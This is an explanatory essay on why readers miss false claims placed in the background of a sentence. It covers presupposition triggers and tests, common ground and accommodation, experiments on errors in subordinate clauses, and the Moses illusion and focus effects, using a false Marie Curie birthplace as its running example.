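# False claims in the background of a sentence: why readers miss them and how often AI answers contain them

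## What it means for a claim to be in the background

A sentence usually carries several pieces of information. One is the main point, and the writer presents the others as asides or as things the reader supposedly already knows. Philosophers and linguists have studied this division since Gottlob Frege's work in the 1890s, mainly to settle what sentences mean and when they are true. Psychologists had a more practical concern, because several of their experiments found that people report a false detail less often when it is not the main point of the sentence.

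Take a falsehood about the physicist Marie Curie, who was born in Warsaw:

- Marie Curie was born in Vienna.
- It was in Vienna that Marie Curie was born.
- Marie Curie, who was born in Vienna, won two Nobel Prizes.
- After Marie Curie left her native Vienna, she studied in Paris.

A reader who trusted any of the four sentences would come away with the same wrong birthplace. The main point of the first two is that Curie was born in Vienna. The last two are mainly about her prizes and her studies, which are real, and mention Vienna only in passing. This raises the questions of whether readers check a claim less when it is mentioned in passing, and how often the errors in AI answers, which many people now read to learn facts, appear that way. Answering either question first requires a definition of "background", which in everyday use can mean at least four things.

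### Presupposed, subordinate, unfocused, not at issue

A presupposition is information that a sentence takes for granted, such as "she had a car" in "she sold her car". An assertion is the claim a sentence puts forward, which a reader can directly agree with or deny. The "after" sentence asserts that Curie studied in Paris, and presupposes that she left Vienna and that Vienna was her native city.

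Subordination is purely grammatical. A claim is subordinate when it appears in a clause that depends on another clause. Subordination often accompanies presupposition, but each can occur without the other. For example, "Marie Curie's birth in Vienna took place in 1867" has only one clause but still presupposes that she was born in Vienna.

The focus of a sentence is the part marked as its newest or most important information, by word order, stress or a construction such as a cleft ("It was X that ..."). "It was in Vienna that Marie Curie was born" puts the false birthplace in focus and presupposes only that Curie was born somewhere, which is true. "It was in 1867 that Marie Curie was born in Vienna" puts the correct year in focus and presupposes the false birthplace. But an experimenter who moves a wrong word out of focus has not necessarily turned the false claim into a presupposition. In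 "It was Marie Curie who was born in Vienna", the word "Vienna" is out of focus, but the sentence presupposes only that somebody was born there. It still asserts the false claim that this person was Curie.

At-issue content is the content that addresses the question under discussion and that a plain "No, that's false" would deny. What counts as at-issue depends on the conversation as well as the grammar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) gives the example of a warning to a student: the speaker will have to go to the Dean "if the T.A. discovers that your work is plagiarized". With the stress on "discovers", the speaker seems to know about the plagiarism already, and the open question is whether the teaching assistant will find out. If the stress is on "plagiarized", the open question is whether the student plagiarized at all.

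The table sorts the claim that Curie was born in Vienna by all four notions, assuming ordinary stress and no special context.

| Sentence | Presupposed | Subordinate | "Vienna" unfocused | Not at issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marie Curie was born in Vienna. | no | no | no | no |
| It was in Vienna that Marie Curie was born. | no | partly | no | no |
| It was Marie Curie who was born in Vienna. | no | partly | yes | no |
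| Marie Curie, who was born in Vienna, won two Nobel Prizes. | no | yes | outside the main focus | usually |
| Marie Curie's birth in Vienna took place in 1867. | yes | no | yes | yes |
| After Marie Curie left her native Vienna, she studied in Paris. | yes | yes | yes | yes |

"Backgrounded claim" is a convenient term for anything with a "yes" or a "usually" in its row of the table, though the rows differ.

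The comma clause "who was born in Vienna", which grammarians call an appositive relative clause, has a "no" under "presupposed". Potts (2005), in *A preliminary case for conventional implicatures*, argues that such a clause normally introduces new information but plays it down. Many writers loosely treat its content as presupposed, which Potts considers a mistake. Syrett and Koev (2014), in *Experimental Evidence for the Truth Conditional Contribution and Shifting Information Status*, cite an obituary that begins "Nora Ephron, who has died aged 71, was the Oscar-nominated screenwriter". The comma clause reports her death, which was news to many readers.

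Potts adds a check that works on the Curie sentences, which is to state the birthplace first and see whether the next sentence sounds redundant. "Marie Curie was born in Vienna. After she left her native Vienna, she studied in Paris" reads normally, because presuppositions suit information the audience already has. "Marie Curie was born in Vienna. Marie Curie, who was born in Vienna, won two Nobel Prizes" is redundant, as a repeated assertion is.

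### Presupposition triggers

Linguists call a word or construction that signals a presupposition a trigger. The class is large. These are the main types, each with the presupposition in brackets:

- Definite descriptions and possessives: "My car wouldn't start." (The speaker has a car.)
- Factive verbs such as "know", "realise" and "regret": "He regrets that he sold the house." (He sold it.)
- Change-of-state verbs such as "stop" and "continue": "The factory has stopped making tyres." (It used to make them.)
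- Clauses of time with "when", "before", "after" or "since": "When John got home, it was raining." (John got home.)
- Words of repetition and addition such as "again" and "too": "The bridge closed again." (It had closed before.)
- Clefts: "It was the neighbour who rang the police." (Somebody rang them.)
- Quantifiers such as "every": "She wrote to every headmaster in Rochdale." (Rochdale has headmasters.)
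- Adverbs of manner: "Jamie ducked quickly." (Jamie ducked.)
- Contrastive stress: "HE set me free." (Somebody did.)

Names and words with built-in restrictions also appear on the usual lists: "bachelor" takes for granted that the person is an adult man.

Linguists dispute some of these triggers. *Preconditions and Projection* (Roberts and Simons, 2023) argues that factive and change-of-state verbs have no presupposition written into their meaning, and that the effect can be predicted from that meaning and the context. "Sue cried before she finished her thesis" can be true even if Sue never finished, whereas the same sentence with "after" requires that she did. Some linguists think clefts only mark focus and are not triggers. *Presupposition* (Giunta, Roccaforte and colleagues, 2025) raises this disagreement because two of the best-known experiments on missed errors used clefts. It also reports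 a theory that focus can suspend a presupposition. Many people find "The king of France is bald" odd because there is no such king, but they find "The Exhibition was visited by the king of France", where the king is in focus, simply false.

### Three tests

The classic test for a background claim is to negate the sentence and see whether the claim remains. On a definition that goes back to the philosopher P. F. Strawson, sentence A presupposes B if B has to be true for A to be either true or false. "Not A" is true exactly when A is false, so it presupposes B too. "Marie Curie was not born in Vienna" no longer contains the false claim that she was born there. Neither does "It was not in Vienna that Marie Curie was born", which presupposes only that she was born somewhere. But "Marie Curie, who was born in Vienna, did not win two Nobel Prizes" still places her birth in Vienna, and so does "After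 Marie Curie left her native Vienna, she did not study in Paris".

A background claim also survives when the sentence is a question. "Was Marie Curie born in Vienna?" and "Was it in Vienna that Marie Curie was born?" leave open whether she was born there. "Did Marie Curie, who was born in Vienna, win two Nobel Prizes?" and "Did Marie Curie study in Paris after she left her native Vienna?" both imply that she was. The technical term for this survival is projection.

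The comma clause passes both tests but isn't a presupposition, so Potts regards survival under negation as necessary but not sufficient for a presupposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recommends testing an inference in several kinds of sentence, because some inferences survive in one kind but not another. For example, "The pie isn't tasty" suggests that the speaker has tried the pie, but "If the pie is tasty, it will go quickly" doesn't.

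The remaining test looks at how a listener would object. *A modification of the "Hey, Wait a Minute" test* (Pearson 2010) credits it to the linguist Kai von Fintel. If someone says "Mary's aunt is visiting today", a listener can reply "Hey, wait a minute, I didn't know Mary has an aunt". Replying "Hey, wait a minute, I didn't know Mary's aunt is visiting today" sounds wrong, because the visit is what the speaker meant to announce. In the Curie examples, a bare "No" in reply to the plain sentence or the cleft denies that Vienna was her birthplace. In reply to the "after" sentence, it seems to deny that she studied in Paris, so a listener who wants to correct the birthplace has to interrupt with "Hey, wait a minute, she was from Warsaw." The comma clause behaves much the same way, so this test, too, picks out what is not at issue and cannot by itself identify a presupposition.

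Syrett and Koev tested this contrast on 42 undergraduates from a linguistics participant pool, using short dialogues built on sentences like "My friend Sophie, a classical violinist, performed a piece by Mozart". When the reply disputed the aside, the students chose "Hey, wait a minute" over "That's not true" 77% of the time. But they also chose "Hey, wait a minute" 54.4% of the time when the reply disputed the main clause. People also use the phrase to soften a disagreement or show surprise, so it is an imprecise test of whether a claim is in the background.

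The "No" half of the test gave a clearer result. In a second experiment, 38 students saw a reply that always began with "No" and chose which part of the sentence it rejected. They picked the main clause 73.9% of the time and the aside 26.1%. Kim and Misra (2025) found in *Hey, wait a minute* that language models lean the same way when they continue a dialogue. The students picked relative clauses at the end of the sentence about a third of the time, more often than those in the middle, so being at issue seems to be a matter of degree. For example, "The Nobel committee honoured Marie Curie, who was born in Vienna" is more open to a plain "No, in Warsaw" than a version with the clause in the middle.

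A false claim is still false when it is in the background, and people usually judge the whole sentence false because of it. Syrett and Koev asked 60 undergraduates to mark sentences true or false, including "Australia, which is a planet, is in the Southern hemisphere". When the main clause was true but an aside in mid-sentence was false, only 6% of answers were "true", compared with 94% when both parts were true. The share rose to 16% when the false aside was inflammatory, such as a claim that Australia belongs to the Axis of Evil. In a follow-up that also allowed "neither true nor false", students still judged the whole sentence false. These judgements are harsher than some philosophers had expected, since they thought people would ignore a false aside. They are also harsher than Potts's account, which gives such sentences two separate truth values. For the Curie example, these would be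 "true" for the prizes and "false" for the birthplace.

The experimenters had told these students to judge truth, and had checked beforehand that students like them knew the facts. Under those conditions, people do catch errors in asides. Someone reading about Curie to find out what she won has not been told to judge truth and may not know the facts.

### Common ground and accommodation

A speaker can successfully take for granted something the audience has never heard. The usual explanation starts from common ground, which the philosopher Robert Stalnaker describes as a body of information that the parties to a conversation presume they share. Two people can know the same fact without it being common ground between them. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024), Betty emails two friends separately to say that she will be in town. Both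 now know it, but it becomes common ground between them only if she writes to them jointly.

In the simplest model the common ground is a set C of possible worlds, meaning all the ways things might be, given what the parties have settled so far. An assertion S shrinks the set:

C + S = the worlds in C that are compatible with S

In the linguist Irene Heim's version, this step is defined only if the presuppositions of S are true in every world in C. Consider a reader who has no idea where Curie was born. In some worlds in C she was born in Warsaw, in some Vienna, and in others somewhere else. The plain sentence is a proposal to remove all but the Vienna worlds, which the reader can accept or refuse. The "after" sentence can't be applied to C yet, because C still contains worlds where she was born elsewhere. The reader first has to remove those worlds, without being asked, and only then can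 remove the worlds in which Curie did not go on to study in Paris. Some linguists propose that the comma clause falls between these two cases, with the writer imposing the cut and leaving little room for negotiation. If the reader accepts the claim about Curie's birthplace, all three sentences leave only Vienna worlds in C.

Accommodation is accepting an unshared presupposition, without comment, so that the conversation can go on. Stalnaker and the linguist Lauri Karttunen described it in 1974, and the philosopher David Lewis named it five years later in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*. Lewis compared conversation to baseball, with one important difference. A batter who walks to first base after three balls has broken the rules, and the count stays at three. In conversation, saying something that requires a presupposition creates that presupposition, within limits and other things being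 equal.

Whether readers accommodate a new background claim depends mostly on how plausible it is. *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High* (Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß, 2025) contrasts "I have to take my dog to the vet" with the same sentence about a penguin. Hearers who know nothing about the speaker's pets will accept the dog more readily. Accommodation works best when the new information is unremarkable and easy to connect with what the audience already knows. Vienna fits both conditions well because it is a European capital with a famous university. "Her native Buenos Aires" would probably stop more readers.

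A reader who knows that Curie came from Warsaw is a harder case for the model. That reader's C contains no worlds in which Curie came from Vienna, so it can't be narrowed to them. According to the model, the exchange should then stall until someone resolves the contradiction. Only experiments can show whether informed readers do stall.

Accommodating a claim doesn't require believing it. Stalnaker (2002) defines common ground in terms of acceptance, which is broader than belief because it also covers assumptions made for the sake of an argument or an inquiry. A juror, for example, can accept the defence's timeline for ten minutes in order to follow the reasoning. In the same way, a reader could accept "Vienna" for the length of a paragraph without believing it. But Stalnaker also treats belief as the default and acceptance without belief as the special case. A doubtful listener can interrupt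 a conversation to question a claim, but someone reading a finished text has nobody to interrupt, and nothing marks the point where they should stop provisionally accepting "Vienna".

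## False facts in main and subordinate clauses

People often miss a false claim made in passing, even when they know the facts and are listening for errors. The main evidence comes from two experiments by the psychologists Linda Baker and Jody Wagner, reported in *Evaluating information for truthfulness* (1987). Baker and Wagner put each false statement of general knowledge in the main clause of a sentence for some participants and in a subordinate clause for others, then compared how often people noticed it.

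Hornby had already found a similar difference in 1974, but with sentences about pictures that participants saw for a fraction of a second. Baker and Wagner wanted to know whether the difference also appears when people check a sentence against what they know. They relied on a rule from composition handbooks, which tell writers to put important ideas in main clauses and lesser ones in modifiers.

### The same false fact in two positions

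Each test sentence combined two facts about one topic. One was true, and the experimenters had falsified the other by changing a single word. These are the two versions for hieroglyphics:

- With the false fact in the main clause: "Hieroglyphics, which is a kind of picture writing, is usually associated with the Russians."
- With the false fact in the subordinate clause: "Hieroglyphics, which is usually associated with the Russians, is a kind of picture writing."

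Both versions make the same two claims. Other items described the liver as an organ found only in humans, or doctors as using rats to let blood. These errors are less obvious than calling Australia a planet, but most students should catch them. To make sure, Baker and Wagner first asked 28 undergraduates how certain they were that each of 120 statements was true or false. They kept the 36 pairs that the students rated correctly with the most confidence.

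The subordinate clause always appeared between commas in the middle of the sentence, so the experiments, strictly speaking, tested asides rather than presuppositions. Applying the results to presupposed claims such as "her native Vienna" requires assuming that readers treat the two similarly.

In the first experiment, 32 other undergraduates listened to 64 recorded sentences and had ten seconds after each one to answer "true" or "false". They were to answer "false" if any part of the sentence was false. Each student heard 18 sentences with an error in the main clause and 18 with an error in the subordinate clause. The remaining 28 sentences were there to stop students from answering "false" every time or listening for one sentence pattern. No student heard both versions of the same sentence.

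On average, the students caught 16.00 of the 18 errors in main clauses (89%) and 14.59 of the 18 in subordinate clauses (81%). The difference was statistically significant whether Baker and Wagner treated the students or the sentences as the random sample, so a few unusual sentences are unlikely to have produced it.

The experimenters did not check what each of these 32 students knew, as Büttner (2002) notes in *Moses and the Ark*, a thesis that tabulates two decades of similar experiments. Students may therefore have missed some of the false facts in both positions because they didn't know the correct ones. But ignorance can't easily explain the difference between the two positions, because every false fact appeared in the main clause for half of the students and in the subordinate clause for the other half.

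A more serious objection is that the main clause always finished last, so the students may have forgotten the middle of the sentence by the time they answered. Baker and Wagner thought this unlikely, since hearing a sentence and answering rarely took more than seven seconds in total. They also asked a separate group to repeat each sentence word for word, which nobody found difficult. But being able to repeat the middle of a sentence doesn't show that people think about it as much as the end. The second experiment addressed this more directly.

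### Errors in paragraphs that people could reread

This time 63 undergraduates read 20 short paragraphs, averaging 95 words, at their own pace and could go back as often as they liked. They knew from the instructions that some of the facts would be false, and their task was to underline each false one and explain what was wrong with it. Fourteen of the paragraphs contained a test sentence, which was never the first or last. The hieroglyphics sentence, for example, came in the middle of a paragraph about the history of writing systems.

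Thirty-three of the students read test sentences with the same structure as before. The other 30 read versions in which "and" joined two clauses of equal rank, such as "Hieroglyphics is usually associated with the Russians and is a kind of picture writing". In both groups, the false fact came first in half of the sentences and second in the rest.

The students then took a multiple-choice test. One question was whether hieroglyphics were used by the Russians, the Egyptians or the American colonists. They answered each question twice, once with what they believed to be correct and once with what they had read in the paragraph. The first answer showed whether they knew enough to catch the error, and the second showed whether they remembered reading it.

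| Test sentence | Where the false fact was | Share caught, corrected for knowledge | Share recognised afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a comma clause | first, in the subordinate clause | .69 | .92 |
| With a comma clause | second, in the main clause | .80 | .89 |
| Two clauses joined by "and" | first | .78 | .92 |
| Two clauses joined by "and" | second | .79 | .91 |

The correction excludes missed false facts if the student didn't know the truth about them. Suppose a student underlines five of the seven false facts in one position, for an uncorrected score of 5/7, or .71. If the multiple-choice test shows that the student knew the truth about only one of the two missed facts, the other is not counted, and the score becomes 5/6, or .83.

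This measure is fairer than the one in the first experiment, but it has a weakness because students took the knowledge test after the reading. A student whom the paragraph had persuaded that hieroglyphics were Russian would have answered "the Russians" and been counted as not knowing the fact. The correction would then have removed a case in which the false claim had done the most harm. The scoring was also generous because it counted an underline as a catch even when the student's explanation was missing or wrong.

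Less attention to the first half of a sentence doesn't explain why people missed more errors in subordinate clauses. In the "and" sentences, they caught .78 of the errors in the first half and .79 in the second. The rate was about the same in all three kinds of main clause and lower only in the subordinate clause. So people seem to check subordinate clauses less, rather than checking a main clause more closely when the sentence also has a subordinate clause.

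A 1997 Dutch experiment by van Jaarsveld, Dijkstra and Hermans, which Büttner includes in the table, is also evidence against a position effect. People judging statements missed a wrong but related word 25.3% of the time when it was near the start and 24.2% when it was near the end.

The recognition scores show that the students did not skip the subordinate clauses altogether. They recognised 92% of the false facts in those clauses, slightly more than in the main clauses beside them. They had underlined far fewer than 92%, so they must have read and remembered many false facts that they never marked. The test offered three options, so some correct answers will have been lucky guesses, but guessing can't account for a score this high. Baker and Wagner concede that a harder test, such as unprompted recall, might have shown that the students processed the subordinate clauses less thoroughly.

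The statistical evidence is weaker than in the first experiment. The crucial result, that the position of the error mattered in one kind of sentence but not in the other, only just passes the conventional threshold for significance. It also comes from comparing two different groups of about thirty students. The two experiments together are more convincing than the second alone because the gaps were similar in size in speech and in writing.

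### How large the effect is

In the first experiment, where people listened, they missed 11% of false facts in main clauses and 19% in asides, a gap of 8 percentage points. In the second, where they read, they missed 20% and 31%, a gap of 11 points. At the second rate, people would miss about one more false fact if nine were moved from main clauses into asides. The effect looks bigger in relative terms if one counts misses instead of catches, because misses rose by more than half in both experiments.

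But most of the errors that readers missed in subordinate clauses would probably have got past them in main clauses too. In the second experiment, readers missed 31% of the false facts in subordinate clauses and 20% of those in main clauses. They had a warning, unlimited time to reread and, as far as the test could tell, the knowledge they needed. That people miss so many errors in either position is a bigger problem than the moderate increase when the error is in a subordinate clause.

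The gap also depends on how obvious the errors are. In a true-or-false test by Syrett and Koev with blatant falsehoods, students accepted 3% of the sentences with a false main clause and 6% of those with a false aside in mid-sentence, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. With roughly 100 answers for each kind of sentence, that is about three mistakes against six, too few to rule out that asides double the misses even when the errors are blatant. Still, very few of these errors got through in either position. In a follow-up, Syrett and Koev also timed the answers and found that people judged false asides no more slowly than "and" sentences with one false half.

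Importance can come from the subject matter as well as from the grammar. Baker and Wagner cite a study by Baker and Anderson in which people looked for contradictions within a text. Participants found more contradictions when these involved a main idea than when they involved a detail, and sentence structure did not determine which ideas were main ideas and which were details.

The participants in both 1987 experiments knew there were errors to find. A 1985 study by Baker gives some idea of how much a warning helps. College students read passages adapted from textbooks, including one about how governors win over legislators. One sentence in it began "As governor of Montana, Ronald Reagan" and described how he entertained legislators at his house. Reagan had been governor of California, and most of the students knew this when the experimenter asked them afterwards.

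Some students were told just to underline anything they found hard to understand, and 24% of them noticed the error about the sitting president. Even among students who were warned that some passages would contradict what they already knew, only 51% noticed it.

The 51% is well below the 69% for subordinate clauses in the later experiment. Baker and Wagner attribute this to the harder task, since the passages ran to 250 words and the students were also looking for two other kinds of problem. The Reagan figures come from a single sentence, with no version that put Montana in the main clause. They show that unwarned readers miss more, but not whether the gap between main and subordinate clauses changes without a warning.

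Baker and Wagner wrote that the gap between main and subordinate clauses would "almost certainly" be greater in normal reading or listening, but they did not test this. Their prediction is plausible, because people told to check everything will also check the subordinate clauses, while people reading for information have no such reason to. Yet the gap could also shrink. If unwarned readers catch only a quarter of all errors, there is less room for a difference between the two kinds of clause. Instructions clearly matter. A University of Glasgow thesis, *Depth of Processing and Semantic Anomalies*, also found that they change how often people report an anomaly, as does the mental load of the task, but neither finding shows whether the gap would grow or shrink.

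A reader who misses an error may not act on it later. Baker and Wagner cite research by Potts and Peterson, which found that people who tend not to use their general knowledge while reading also tend to store what a text tells them separately from the rest of what they know. If that holds for false asides, some readers may remember the claim that hieroglyphics were Russian only as part of that paragraph and never use it elsewhere. This would be encouraging, but Baker and Wagner offer it only as a possibility.

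Another limit is that every false aside in the experiments was in the middle of its sentence. Asides at the end are more often at issue, so readers may scrutinize them more. The "and" sentences don't test this because they contain no asides.

### When the subordinate clause carries the main point

The writing-handbook rule that important ideas go in main clauses has many exceptions. In "I think she's coming tomorrow", the main clause is "I think", but most people who say this are talking about her arrival. When the main clause has more content, as in "the T.A. discovers that ...", either clause can be the main point, depending on the conversation.

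Danish is useful for studying this because its word order can mark the difference. "Not" follows the verb in a main clause and comes before it in a standard subordinate clause, but speakers often use main-clause order in subordinate clauses too. *Forgrunding af ledsætninger* ("Foregrounding of subordinate clauses"; Christensen, Christensen and Jensen, 2016) describes a large collection of recorded speech in which speakers did so 79% of the time after openers with little content, such as "it is the case that", and 45% of the time after a mixed group of other main clauses. Christensen and colleagues think main-clause order signals that the subordinate clause carries the main point. If so, people should pay more attention to subordinate clauses with that order.

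They tested this on 59 students at the University of Copenhagen, although their statistical models cover only 53. The students read 24 test sentences, based on things people had actually said, and then read each one again with one word in the subordinate clause changed. They had to say whether anything had changed and, if so, what the original word was. In half of the sentences, the main clause had little content, for example "One should bear in mind that heating isn't included in the rent she pays". In the other half, it had more content and was usually about somebody learning something, such as "It took her many years to realise that ...".

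The method measures how well a reader has taken in a particular word. Sanford, Price and Sanford (2009) explain in *Enhancement and suppression effects resulting from information structuring in sentences* that people who have stored a word only roughly won't notice when a closely related word replaces it. For example, someone who has registered only that Curie came from a central European capital could easily miss a change from Vienna to Prague.

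The Copenhagen students noticed 44% of the changes overall, and did better when the main clause had little content. When the subordinate clause had standard word order, the estimated odds of noticing a change were about four times as high after such a main clause as after a fuller one. When it had main-clause word order, the odds were a little over twice as high. Main-clause order helped the students notice changes after fuller main clauses, but not after those with little content, where the subordinate clause was presumably already the main point.

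Recalling the original word was harder, and the students did so 30% of the time. Thin openers helped here too, but word order had no reliable benefit. After thin openers, main-clause order made recall worse, which Christensen and colleagues could not explain.

The comparison between openers is less well controlled than the one between word orders. Every sentence appeared in both word orders, but the thin openers and the fuller main clauses introduced different subordinate clauses, with different words changed. One change after a thin opener turned "she" into "he". One after a fuller main clause replaced a Danish word for "before" with another that means the same, which is surely harder to spot. The statistical model allows for some sentences being easier than others, but with only twelve of each kind, the choice of words could explain part of the advantage. The experiment also contained no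 false facts, so it measured attention to wording and not whether people check what they read.

With those reservations, the result matters for sentences that start with "It is worth noting that" or "It is important to remember that", which are close English equivalents of the Danish "one should bear in mind that". In "It is worth noting that Marie Curie was born in Vienna", the false birthplace is the main point, and "No, in Warsaw" is a natural reply. This is so even though the claim is in a subordinate clause and would still be implied if the sentence began "It is not worth noting that". Readers will probably check the claim about as carefully as they would if the sentence were just "Marie Curie was born in Vienna", and perhaps more carefully, because the opening words draw attention to it.

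Counting the false claims in subordinate clauses is therefore not enough to count background errors. A claim introduced by "It is worth noting that" is in a subordinate clause, but it is usually a main point. In "It is worth noting that Marie Curie, who was born in Vienna, won two Nobel Prizes", the opener draws attention to the prizes. The claim about Vienna is still an aside, like the one about the Russians in the sentence about hieroglyphics.

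## The Moses question and the effect of focus

People also miss more errors when a sentence emphasizes something other than the wrong word. Most experiments on this use a trick question about Moses and the Ark, but the earliest used pictures.

Hornby (1974), in *Surface structure and presupposition*, had people listen to a sentence, glimpse a picture and decide whether the sentence described it correctly. Each sentence was either a cleft, such as "It is the boy who is stroking the dog", or a pseudocleft, such as "The one who is stroking the dog is the boy". Both examples put the boy in focus and presuppose that somebody is stroking the dog. A picture of a girl stroking the dog contradicts the focused part, and a picture of the boy stroking a cat contradicts the presupposed part. Participants made more mistakes when the mismatch was in the presupposed part. In a second experiment, Hornby found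 that combining several grammatical features of English in a sentence makes its presupposition stronger.

People saw the picture too briefly to check everything, so they probably looked first for whatever the sentence emphasised. The picture also contained everything they needed to know. Later experimenters used facts that people already knew instead of a picture.

### The Moses question

In 1981 the psychologists Erickson and Mattson asked people, "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" Many answered "two", even though they knew that Noah took the animals. This is a semantic illusion, in which someone fails to notice a wrong word or name in a sentence despite knowing the right one. The question is only about the number of animals and presupposes that Moses took them on the Ark.

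Erickson and Mattson warned their participants that some questions might be unanswerable. Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020) report in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* that the participants still answered 52.3% of the distorted questions as if nothing were wrong. That figure is based on only four distorted questions.

Erickson and Mattson considered whether the illusion might occur because a question draws attention to the answer and away from everything else. They turned the questions into statements, such as "Moses took two animals of each kind on the Ark", and asked people to judge them true or false. If the search for an answer caused the illusion, the illusion should have disappeared. People still accepted 26.5% of the false statements, and Erickson and Mattson concluded that focus was not the underlying cause.

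The result rules out the search for an answer as the only cause. But the rate also fell by half, as one would expect if focus were one of several causes. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first experiment showed each question on a computer for five seconds and the second used printed booklets. Büttner later presented the same material as both questions and statements, and also found more illusions with questions.

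### Moving Moses into focus

In 1988 Brédart and Modolo tested focus more directly, using French sentences. They kept the true-or-false task and used clefts to move the wrong name in and out of focus:

- "It was Moses who took two animals of each kind on the Ark."
- "It was two animals of each kind that Moses took on the Ark."

People accepted 9.2% of the false sentences when the wrong name was in focus and 34.1% when something else was. This gap of 25 percentage points is much larger than the 8 to 11 points that Baker and Wagner found between main and subordinate clauses. But it doesn't prove that focus matters more than clause type, because the studies used different sentences, languages and errors.

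Clefts also change the grammar of a sentence, which may make it harder to understand. Most of Brédart and Modolo's sentences with the wrong name in focus began "It was X who ...", while most of the others used the more complex "It was X that ...". In 1989, to address this, Brédart and Docquier left the sentence unchanged and put either the wrong name or another word in underlined capitals. The difference in how often readers noticed the wrong name was smaller than with clefts, but still large.

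| Method | Share of errors missed, emphasis on the name | Share missed, emphasis elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Clefts (Brédart and Modolo) | 9.2% | 34.1% |
| Underlined capitals (Brédart and Docquier) | 13.5% | 31.7% |

These experiments can't easily separate focus from presupposition. *The contribution of fronto-parietal regions to sentence comprehension* (Raposo and Marques, 2013) describes a cleft as having one part that expresses the focus and another that expresses a presupposition. "It was two animals of each kind that Moses took on the Ark" leaves "Moses" out of focus and also falsely presupposes that Moses took something on the Ark. In "It was Moses who ...", the wrong name is in focus and the presupposition, that somebody took two animals of each kind, is true. Brédart and Modolo therefore changed both the focus and the truth of the presupposition. Linguists who think that clefts only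 mark focus would say that the experiment tested only focus.

The capitals also don't show whether focus or presupposition explains the effect, because contrastive stress is itself usually listed as a presupposition trigger. "Moses took TWO animals of each kind" arguably presupposes that Moses took some. A cleaner test would keep the wrong word out of focus throughout and vary only what the sentence presupposes. It could use two of the earlier Curie sentences, "It was Marie Curie who was born in Vienna" and "It was in 1867 that Marie Curie was born in Vienna", since only the second presupposes the false birthplace. If readers missed "Vienna" equally often in both, focus would be enough to explain the effect. The distinction matters because, in later experiments, focus did not help readers notice presupposed errors.

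### Better detection or more suspicion?

Emphasis might also make people more suspicious without making them better at telling true sentences from false ones. Someone who answers "false" to every sentence will catch every error. To rule this out, an experimenter must also count false alarms, which are correct sentences that people reject.

Kamas, Reder and Ayers (1996) tested the effect of focus in *Partial matching in the Moses illusion*. Students first studied the correct facts, with capitals on the name ("NOAH took two animals ..."), on the answer ("Noah took TWO animals ...") or on nothing. They then answered questions, half of which contained a wrong name or word. The students missed 24% of these errors after studying the "NOAH" version and 33% after studying the "TWO" version. But they also wrongly objected to slightly more of the correct questions after the "NOAH" version, 4% against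 3%. When the researchers took both kinds of response into account, the students' ability to tell good questions from bad ones did not differ significantly between the conditions. The researchers concluded that the capitals had made people more willing to object, and suggested that the earlier focus results had the same explanation.

That conclusion goes further than this experiment can support. The difference in readiness to object was not statistically significant either, and only 27 students contributed data. The capitals were also in the sentences people studied beforehand, not in the questions. In a later experiment, Kamas and colleagues put capitals in the questions without commenting on them, and the illusion rate was 27%, against 32% without capitals. According to Büttner's summary, people in that version became readier to object and also somewhat better at spotting the errors.

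Capitals are an obvious hint that the experimenter is interested in a particular word, so they could easily make readers suspicious. A cleft is more ordinary grammar, but suspicion could still explain some of Brédart and Modolo's 25-point gap. Testing this would require checking how often people wrongly reject "It was Noah who took two animals of each kind on the Ark".

### Small and large changes in meaning

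In change detection, the method used in the Copenhagen experiment on Danish sentences, people only have to say whether a word has changed between two readings, so the task doesn't depend on world knowledge. Sturt, Sanford and colleagues used it to study focus in *Linguistic focus and good-enough representations* (2004). They varied whether the changed word was in focus and how much its meaning changed, with small changes such as "cider" to "beer" and large ones such as "cider" to "music". Participants noticed small changes less often when the word was out of focus, but they noticed large changes well whether or not it was in focus.

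This suggests that people still read words that are out of focus. They take in enough to notice when a drink is replaced with something that isn't a drink, but may not take in which drink it was.

Raposo and Marques found a similar contrast with false facts. They asked 17 Portuguese speakers in a brain scanner to judge sentences true or false, with four and a half seconds for each. The errors in the false sentences were all in the unfocused part of a cleft. Some were close to the truth, as in "It was the terrible stepmother who tried to kill Cinderella with a poisoned apple", where the victim should be Snow White. Others were distant, as in a sentence saying that hunters killed Bambi's mother on the beach. The participants correctly judged 77% of sentences with distant errors, but only 38% of those with close errors.

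Some participants may not have known the stories, so Raposo and Marques tested their knowledge afterwards. Even when participants knew the right answer, they had missed 60% of the close errors. Readers therefore miss some out-of-focus errors much more often than others.

### Why people catch Nixon and miss Moses

Erickson and Mattson noticed in 1981 that the choice of name matters, because the illusion disappeared when they replaced "Moses" with "Nixon". Similarity of meaning causes the illusion much more reliably than similarity of sound. Names that only sounded like the right one produced an average illusion rate of 13.5%, but Büttner's breakdown shows rates of 0%, 0%, 1% and 53% for the four questions, so nearly all of the effect came from one question.

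Psychologists have considered several simpler explanations for the illusion and found evidence against each:

- **People notice the error but politely ignore it.** Reder and Kusbit (1991) asked some participants to overlook wrong words and others to report them. If people normally noticed the errors and let them pass, reporting should have been at least as easy as overlooking. It was slower and less accurate.
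- **People don't read the name properly.** Erickson and Mattson had participants read the questions aloud, and the illusion persisted. Reder and Kusbit also measured reading times word by word. If anything, people spent longer on the wrong word when they missed the error than when they caught it.
- **People can't recall the right fact in time.** Reder and Kusbit had participants study the correct facts just before the test. They answered faster and knew more of the answers, but were no better at catching the wrong words.

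Speckmann and Unkelbach were not fully convinced by the evidence against the politeness explanation, because it assumes that participants remember and follow unusual instructions. They gave 98 students multiple-choice questions that always included "can't say" as an option, so the students could point out an error without being rude. The students still gave the "Moses" answer to 49% of the distorted questions. In later experiments participants could win or lose money on their answers, but this reduced the illusion only slightly, so laziness can't be the main reason either.

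The explanation that Reder and Kusbit were left with is partial matching. It works roughly like this:

1. The words of the question call up what the reader has stored about the Ark.
2. The reader compares the terms in the question with that memory, looking for overlap in meaning and not for an exact match.
3. If a term overlaps enough, the reader accepts it and goes on to the answer.
4. If the overlap is too small, the reader notices that something is wrong.

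Moses and Noah are both male leaders from the Old Testament, so readers usually don't notice when "Moses" replaces "Noah". Nixon was also a male leader, but as a modern American politician he has so little in common with Noah that readers usually notice the error. This tolerance for inexact matches is useful most of the time, because people rarely describe a thing twice in the same words. A listener who insisted on exact matches would hardly ever find anything in memory.

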